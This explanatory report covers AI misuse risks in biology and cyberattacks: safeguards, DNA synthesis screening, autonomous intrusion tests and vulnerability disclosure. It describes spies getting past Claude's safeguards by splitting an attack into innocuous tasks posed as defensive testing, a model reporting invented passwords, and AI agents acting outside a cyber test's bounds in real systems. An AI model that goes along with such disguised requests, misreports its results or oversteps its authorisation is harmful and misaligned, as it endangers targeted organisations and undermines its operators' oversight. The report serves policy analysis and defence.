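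Classifiers also miss danger spread across many reasonable requests. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The researchers had tried to hide the purpose of their work. One reportedly asked for help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus, a request an ordinary laboratory could equally make.

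### Vetted access for researchers

Checking users can recover some of the lost benefit. Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Claude Fable has strong biological and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in late August that the first participants had joined a life-sciences programme the company was developing with the US government. Other biologists and chemists still had to use the weaker Opus models. Anthropic had expanded the programme by the time it released version 5.2 in November.

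Vetting takes time and favours researchers at institutions that a company in California can easily check. A small laboratory in Kenya may have just as good a reason to study a virus but much more trouble proving it. Vetting also confirms identity more reliably than intent. The virologists in the Tom's Guide report had institutional ties, and Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, whose scientists could have excellent credentials. Someone could also steal an approved user's account.

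### What happens when anyone can download the model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier or an account, and can remove its trained refusals with a little extra training. Filtering the training data still works after the download, because the model never learned the filtered information, but it protects people only if the open model's developer does it.

Restrictions on the leading models therefore mainly delay access to their capabilities. Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI companies are seven to eight months behind in AI generally. If the gap is the same in biology and one of these companies publishes its model's weights, anyone could download a model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in early 2027. Both conditions are uncertain, but model safeguards could plausibly protect against attacks for months rather than years. DNA screening doesn't have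 this weakness, because a supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used.

### How a supplier screens a DNA order

Scientists demonstrated in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and private organisations developed screening software for suppliers a few years later, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Screening usually has four steps:

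1. **Order.** A customer enters a sequence on the supplier's website. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives prices of 7 to 9 cents per base pair, or letter of DNA, at some companies. A gene of 1,500 letters would cost about $120.
2. **Sequence match.** Software compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches.
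3. **Customer check.** The supplier verifies who is ordering and, if the software has flagged the sequence, whether they have a legitimate use for it.
4. **Decision.** The supplier ships the DNA, asks for more information, or refuses and reports the order.

Because dangerous orders are rare, even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and the software flags nine of those ten along with 1 percent of the harmless orders. Staff then have about 10,000 false alarms to review, or roughly 1,100 for every dangerous order flagged. At half an hour each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. The industry can afford that, but a reviewer who has cleared a thousand innocent customers in a row may not look closely at the next one.

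A quick customer check shortens the list of orders that need closer review. If it cleared 95 percent of the false alarms and wrongly cleared one dangerous order, about 500 harmless orders and eight dangerous ones would remain. If the software were made more sensitive and flagged 5 percent of harmless orders, staff would start with 50,000 false alarms.

Screening works only if enough suppliers do it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Monrad and colleagues at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target for 2030 of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. If two out of ten suppliers don't screen, an attacker who chooses at random has an 80 percent chance of picking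 one that does, but an attacker who knows which two don't can order from one of them.

### When AI redesigned the toxins

Sequence matching depends on a dangerous order resembling something already in the database. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), led by researchers at Microsoft, tested that assumption in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants designed to change the sequence but keep the shape that makes the protein work. They then ran the variants through four screening programs.

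The screening programs missed many of the AI-designed toxin variants. The team told the developers before publishing, and updated software caught about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers did not make any of the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked. An attacker would have to make and test them to find out. The study is good evidence that AI can weaken screening and that developers can repair it, provided researchers find the gap before attackers do.

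Toolmakers could also mark the proteins their tools design. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes SynthID Bio, an early Google DeepMind method that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without harming their function. A supplier could then tell which tool had produced an unfamiliar sequence, which would help clear honest customers. But an attacker could use a design tool that adds no watermark.

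### The law in the US, EU and UK

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that makes screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders a condition of federal life-sciences funding. It replaces a 2024 framework, described by the US health agency ASPR, that also applied to federally funded researchers but relied mainly on suppliers to certify themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone receiving this funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic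 Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

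The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded companies, laboratories or individuals. Suppliers that also have publicly funded customers may screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reporting by *Science* in which biosecurity experts pointed out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that someone could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use and that scientists can alter a pathogen without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but questioned whether NIST would get enough money to do the work.

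A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 by Republican Tom Cotton with Democrat Amy Klobuchar would close some of these gaps. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Providers would undergo audits and support a system for detecting split orders without revealing customers' private data, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress.

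Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it in June, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the groups of signatories). Supporting it is easy for AI companies, since another industry would do most of the work. The manufacturers' support is more telling, although those that already screen would benefit if cheaper rivals had to do the same. Even the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* call screening a "stopgap" until the government has a fuller system for biosecurity.

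In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that includes gene synthesis screening (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it. In October 2024, the British government published guidance that asked gene synthesis suppliers to screen but did not legally oblige them to.

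National laws leave an attacker free to order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could still spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to US customers. That should work best on large exporters, since a small supplier with no American customers would lose nothing by ignoring the rules.

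### Detecting an outbreak and limiting its spread

If prevention fails, the first task is to detect the outbreak. Most laboratory tests detect one known pathogen, so they can miss a new one. Anthropic's framework proposes surveillance that can also detect unknown pathogens. A laboratory can sequence the genetic material in wastewater from a city or an airport and look for any unfamiliar sequence that keeps becoming more common. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak twelve days sooner means finding it at one-eighth the size. The method is expensive because most of the genetic material sequenced comes from harmless microbes. It can also miss an outbreak while few people are infected, and it helps only if officials act on the warning.

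Respirators can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen. Anthropic wants governments to stockpile reusable ones for essential workers, so that hospitals, power stations and food suppliers can keep operating. The respirators have to fit well, and they don't help against a disease that spreads through food or insect bites. Governments would also have to buy them before an outbreak, when they seem least necessary.

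Cleaner indoor air needs no effort from the people it protects. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter what they recirculate or use ultraviolet light to inactivate microbes. If each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, cleaner air that prevents 40 percent of infections would lower that average to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. If each infected person infects three others, the same improvement would lower the average only to 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing, but more slowly. Refitting millions of buildings would take many years, which may be why Anthropic starts with places such as hospitals, schools and transport hubs.

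Vaccines and medicines take longer to arrive, even when they are designed quickly. Moderna settled the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. Anthropic therefore asks for faster design as well as adaptable factories, stocks of ingredients and trial plans prepared in advance. It also wants more research on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, which doctors could use before anyone has developed a specific treatment.

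Anthropic argues that its measures also help in natural outbreaks. This is true of most of the spending on detection and response, but not of gene synthesis screening, which does nothing to stop a virus that passes from animals to people.

| Measure | Helps in a natural outbreak? | Helps if the attacker uses an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | No | Only if that model's developer did it |
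| Refusals, classifiers and vetted access | No | No |
| Gene synthesis screening | No | Yes, if the attacker orders DNA |
| Tracing the source of an attack | Very little | Yes |
| Surveillance for unknown pathogens | Yes | Yes |
| Respirators and cleaner air | Yes, for airborne diseases | Yes, for airborne diseases |
| Rapid vaccines and broad antivirals | Yes | Yes |

Someone who thinks AI adds almost nothing to the danger could still support the measures in the last three rows. The value of the first two depends almost entirely on AI providing real uplift. Screening is in between, since it also hinders attackers who don't use AI. Tracing an attack to its source hinders them too, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a form of deterrence. A government that expects to be identified has more to lose by attacking, although the prospect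 may not deter someone who is willing to die.

Gronvall called DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

The British government is now paying for some of that work. On 24 October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit organisation with up to £300 million in support. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, both of which would help in natural outbreaks. It will work with Britain's health, animal-health and defence science agencies, and with the medicines regulator on preparing for emergencies. Working with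 the regulator could matter a great deal if testing and approval remain the slowest steps.

Only £100 million of the total is government funding. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. These contributions are useful to a laboratory that plans to rely on frontier AI, but they probably cost the companies less than their stated value, and they can't pay for sequencing machines or clinical trials. Respirator stockpiles and cleaner indoor air are not among the laboratory's first tasks, so the government would have to fund them separately.

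## What AI can do in cyberattacks

The evidence on what AI can do in cyberattacks is much more direct than the evidence on biological weapons, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated company network but can't ethically ask a novice to build a real biological weapon. By December 2026, the best models could take over a fairly well-secured simulated network without human help. Researchers know far less about how models would do against a security team that fights back, or how much damage models have already caused.

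### The stages of an intrusion

A criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital first has to learn what software it runs and who works there. Then he gets in, perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw. The first computer he reaches rarely holds anything valuable, so he gains more control over it, finds more passwords and moves on to other machines. Finally, he copies or locks the patient records, and he has to finish before anyone stops him.

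| Stage | What models could do by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People still did this in the best-documented real campaign |
| Studying the target | Alone, in simulated networks |
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | Alone, even in widely used software, though many attempts fail |
| Gaining control and spreading | Alone, in simulated networks with nobody on guard |
| Attacking industrial systems | Not reliably: 3 of 10 attempts in a British test that predates the newest models |
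| Evading a security team | Unproven, because the main tests had no security team |

### Finding flaws and writing exploits

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model on real software. It did this because most older tests had become too easy for the model, and because the model could not have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its findings and wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, another copy removed trivial reports, and human professionals checked the most serious ones before Anthropic told the maintainers.

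In about a month, the model found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total for all thousand runs on OpenBSD is a fairer measure of the cost. That total was under $20,000 and also covered several dozen other findings.

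The total is partly an extrapolation. When the post appeared, professionals had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic could describe only a few. It published digital fingerprints of some of the others so it can later prove it had them at the time.

Claude Mythos Preview improved most over Claude Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment. The test left out the sandbox, a barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, so these exploits were not complete attacks on a Firefox user. Mythos Preview also failed in some cases. For example, it found a flaw in software that separates customers' programs on shared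 computers, but could not turn it into a working exploit. In a follow-up from May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

Novices gain more from AI in cyberattacks than they did in Active Site's biology laboratory. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. The model does all the work on a computer, so the user needs no manual skill. However, the engineers had expert colleagues and unrestricted access to the model, and the company reports these cases as anecdotes, without a comparison group.

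### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion requires many steps in the right order, and tests of single flaws do not measure whether a model can complete such a sequence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack on this network has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

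AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial systems, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacker began with a foothold inside.

AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the design had gone through a security review and the builders had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve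 Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent on this network, but they are weak evidence about other networks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra should not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

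The lack of a security team in the test could matter a great deal. Suppose an intrusion takes 30 actions that might raise an alarm, and staff have a 5 percent chance of noticing and responding to each one. Even an intruder with perfect technical skill would then get through only 21 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, the intruder would get through 74 percent of the time. A model that acts carelessly because the test has no penalty for it could do much worse against a bank with security staff on a night shift than in the test, but perhaps no worse against a school with one part-time technician.

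### How quickly the ability is growing

DIGIT reports that models completed fewer than 9 percent of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. No model could do expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. AISI measured that time for over a third of its tasks and estimated it for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks at that success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

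Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models solved nearly all of them, so AISI can't tell how much further their ability extends. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes models comparable but understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Lyptus Research, which used ten security professionals for comparison, independently found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*). The direction and rough speed of progress are well established, at least for tasks without defenders.

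### AI in real intrusions

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in a hacking campaign, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tried to enter about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on the subject, lists the campaign as the first documented large-scale case of its kind. The operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions. They split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

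If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This assumes that labour limited the number of operations and that the automated work is as good as the staff's own. The invented passwords cast doubt on the second assumption. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

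AI agents have also entered real systems without an attacker directing them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In August, agents acted outside the bounds of a cyber test during an AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs. These cases confirm that models can get into real systems as well as simulated ones, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals use models to do so.

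### The weaknesses in cryptography

Most attacks go around encryption, for example by stealing a password. In late 2026, AI began to find weaknesses in the encryption itself. Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, everyone who relies on the affected encryption method has to replace it, because correcting a few lines of code won't fix the problem.

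On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST approved to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not name any algorithm or publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

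Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint notice from the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both assessments can be true, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them years later if a method fails, which would matter for military secrets but not for a grocery payment. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, add that Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on quantum-era encryption the same week, which independent cryptographers considered impractical.

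Accounts differ on whether the government tried to stop the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He writes that the administration then asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them paused. The companies' statement did not announce a pause. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one.

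Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues that a pause can't be justified by assuming that rivals could learn these methods only by stealing them. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she supports careful disclosure but warns that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, is more worried and expects AI to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure (Nolan (2026), in *This isn’t over*).

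The case for continuing to look for weaknesses in encryption seems stronger than the case for stopping, provided the companies can keep the results secret. Defenders need years to replace encryption, and they would start later if nobody had found the weaknesses. But if an adversary stole the results, it could exploit the weaknesses while most of the world was still using the old encryption.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

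An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the defender has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, while the attacker independently has a 10 percent chance. The attacker then has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If the defender's chance of finding each flaw rises to 99 percent, the attacker's chance of success drops to about 10 percent.

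Attackers can also act immediately on what they find. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the British cyber official who thinks AI favours attackers, began his case with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical while defensive ones are political. An intruder can use a working exploit the same evening, but to install a patch, a hospital may need a manager's approval, a test on spare equipment and a night when it can switch the system off.

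Publishing a patch can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for patched flaws using little more than a public identifier and the corrected code. One of the harder ones took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues write that this work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Anyone who installs updates once a month now runs a greater risk, even if the software's maintainers have done everything right.

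Defenders have advantages too. They own the code, so they can search it for flaws before they release it, and they can use the best model if developers give them access first, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. The calculation above is also too pessimistic in one respect, because two similar models tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first with a model as good as the attacker's will have removed much of what the attacker would find. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 extra flaws in its April release of Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview's help, more than 20 times its monthly average. The source is a marketing page, but the number of fixes is a concrete result.

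Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers from language models in the long run, but think attackers may gain more at first. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers, as people had feared, but maintainers now rely on them to find flaws early. The comparison is reasonable for software with active maintainers, but the newest models can also plan and carry out an intrusion, which fuzzers cannot do.

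Both sides are probably right about different organisations. A browser that updates itself on millions of computers should become safer, because its maker can find and deliver fixes quickly. A water company with control software from a supplier that no longer exists gains little from AI that finds flaws, since nobody will fix them. Better code also doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. The balance over the next few years therefore depends more on how many important systems resemble the water company's than on how well models find flaws.

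### How much damage anyone has measured

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned on 3 November that incidents could see an unprecedented rise within months. He based the warning on AI's ability to find and exploit old flaws at a new scale, not on new kinds of attack invented by AI. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month. As in September, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

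The NCSC has forecast AI's effects on cyberattacks much more firmly than it has measured them. It considers it highly likely that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), and it warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*). In December, Microsoft's president described a surge in attacks, but the surge alone is not evidence that AI caused it.

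Attributing attacks to AI is difficult because a victim's records show what an intruder did, but seldom whether a person or a model chose the commands. Anthropic could identify the espionage campaign because the spies used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record. Victims can also take months to discover a careful intrusion, so they may not discover some attacks from autumn 2026 until 2027. The lack of measured damage is good evidence against an immediate wave of obvious attacks, such as ransomware that shuts down hospitals every day, but weak evidence about espionage.

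The most useful single figure would be the share of AI-found flaws that criminals or spies exploit before maintainers release a patch. It would have to come with the total number of flaws found. Suppose attackers used to exploit 20 of every year's 1,000 serious flaws before maintainers fixed them, or 2 percent. If AI raises the total to 10,000 and attackers exploit 50 before a patch, the share falls to 0.5 percent, but the number exploited more than doubles.

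Researchers would also need to know how long attackers take to exploit a flaw once a patch for it is released, and how long users take to install the patch. If attackers need one day and the typical hospital needs 30, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, however quickly the maintainer wrote the patch. Insurers and police could record AI involvement in the incidents they investigate, using the same definition each year, and compare total losses with the trend before 2026.

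AISI could settle part of the argument sooner by repeating the Zero Energy test with a competent security team on duty. If GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded once in 12 attempts instead of every time, ordinary monitoring would be an effective defence against current models. If it still succeeded ten times, even well-run companies would have reason to worry.

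## Cyber-defence: limiting access and fixing software faster

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still do most of the later work. Governments and developers have responded by giving defenders the strongest models before attackers can get them and by trying to speed up repairs.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

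Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a free program for unpacking compressed files, which hundreds of companies have built into their own products. Someone has to reproduce the problem and check that an attacker could use it. The finder then privately tells the program's maintainer, who writes and releases a patch. The companies have to add the patch to their products, and their customers have to install the update.

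| Step | Who does it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher or an AI model | Hours or days for a model |
| Validation | The finder or an outside security firm | Varies; the slowest step in Anthropic's programme |
| Private report | The finder | Starts a deadline, traditionally 90 days |
| Patch | The maintainer | About two weeks for a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview |
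| Deployment | Software suppliers and users | Hours for a browser that updates itself, months or years for some hospital equipment |

The two-week figure comes from Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It is probably too optimistic, because the average can include only flaws already fixed. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

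Finders set a deadline because some maintainers would otherwise ignore the report. When the deadline expires, the finder publishes the flaw even if no patch exists. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day convention relies on outdated assumptions, such as that the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has reached a similar conclusion. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year, and that the risk of someone malicious finding the same flaws has grown.

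*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from 1 January 2027. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days.

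A shorter deadline puts pressure on a company that has been slow to assign engineers, but it doesn't give a volunteer maintainer more time. If a maintainer receives ten serious reports on the same day and each takes five days to fix, all ten patches are ready by day 50, well within a 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, four flaws become public without a patch, or two if the maintainer gets the 14-day extension that Anthropic offers. Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project, which would avoid this problem but leave some flaws unreported for longer.

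The two organisations differ on what should happen after a patch comes out. Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update. Silvanovich thinks this wait is no longer meaningful, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once and secrecy gives users a false sense of safety. She calls the assumption that attackers exploit flaws instantly a reasonable but imperfect model of their behaviour. The wait probably still hinders criminals who would copy a published method but wouldn't analyse a patch themselves, though it does little against a well-equipped spy agency.

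### How a backlog builds up

If researchers find 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers fix 300, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 700 a month and reaches 8,400 after a year. Doubling the rate of discovery would raise that to 20,400. Doubling the rate of repair instead would cut it to 4,800, but the backlog would still grow.

Anthropic's work on open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, shows the same pattern on a real scale. By May it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month from this one company and fixed about 100. The number of unpatched flaws tripled,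 from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At 100 a month, clearing them would take nearly four years even if no more arrived.

The reports cover only some of what the models have found. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed but had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that nobody planned to fix, and others went unreported because nobody had time to report them. Anthropic reported another 3,225 findings without outside review, so these may include false alarms.

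The patch count is probably also too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The backlog may also contain fewer dangerous flaws than its size suggests. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. It also describes five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data: three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability.

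Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data for deciding which flaws to fix first, so the company benefits if customers distrust raw counts. But Anthropic later lowered three of its own totals, in November, because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of them.

The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained earlier that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a "fantastic PR move". By November Anthropic had published details of many flaws whose deadlines had passed, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy. The complaint about patches still stands, although the fault lies mostly with how free software is maintained. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report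 flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

Flaws are fixed much faster when the people who find them own the code. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Most of the flaws were in their own software, so they didn't have to persuade a volunteer maintainer or wait for a reply. This comparison doesn't adjust for how serious the flaws were, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a shortage of maintainers is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of good models.

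### Giving defenders the strongest models first

The best-known example of staged access is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview. Its first partners make or maintain software that many other organisations rely on. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them with those ratings. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

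OpenAI has preferred to give more defenders access sooner. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, argues that criminals can already do real harm with mid-tier models, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If so, keeping the best models from most defenders leaves them badly equipped against attacks that are already possible. OpenAI earns money from wider access, but its argument is sound for ordinary crime. It is weaker for the most difficult attacks, where the newest models help most.

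Both companies now vet users as a middle course between secrecy and general release. For example, a tester hired by a bank to attack its systems can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use publicly available Claude models without some of their safeguards. In August OpenAI also began supplying its cyber models through more security companies, which build them into products their customers already use (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)). Vetting has much the same weaknesses here as it does for biologists, since a thief can steal an approved account.

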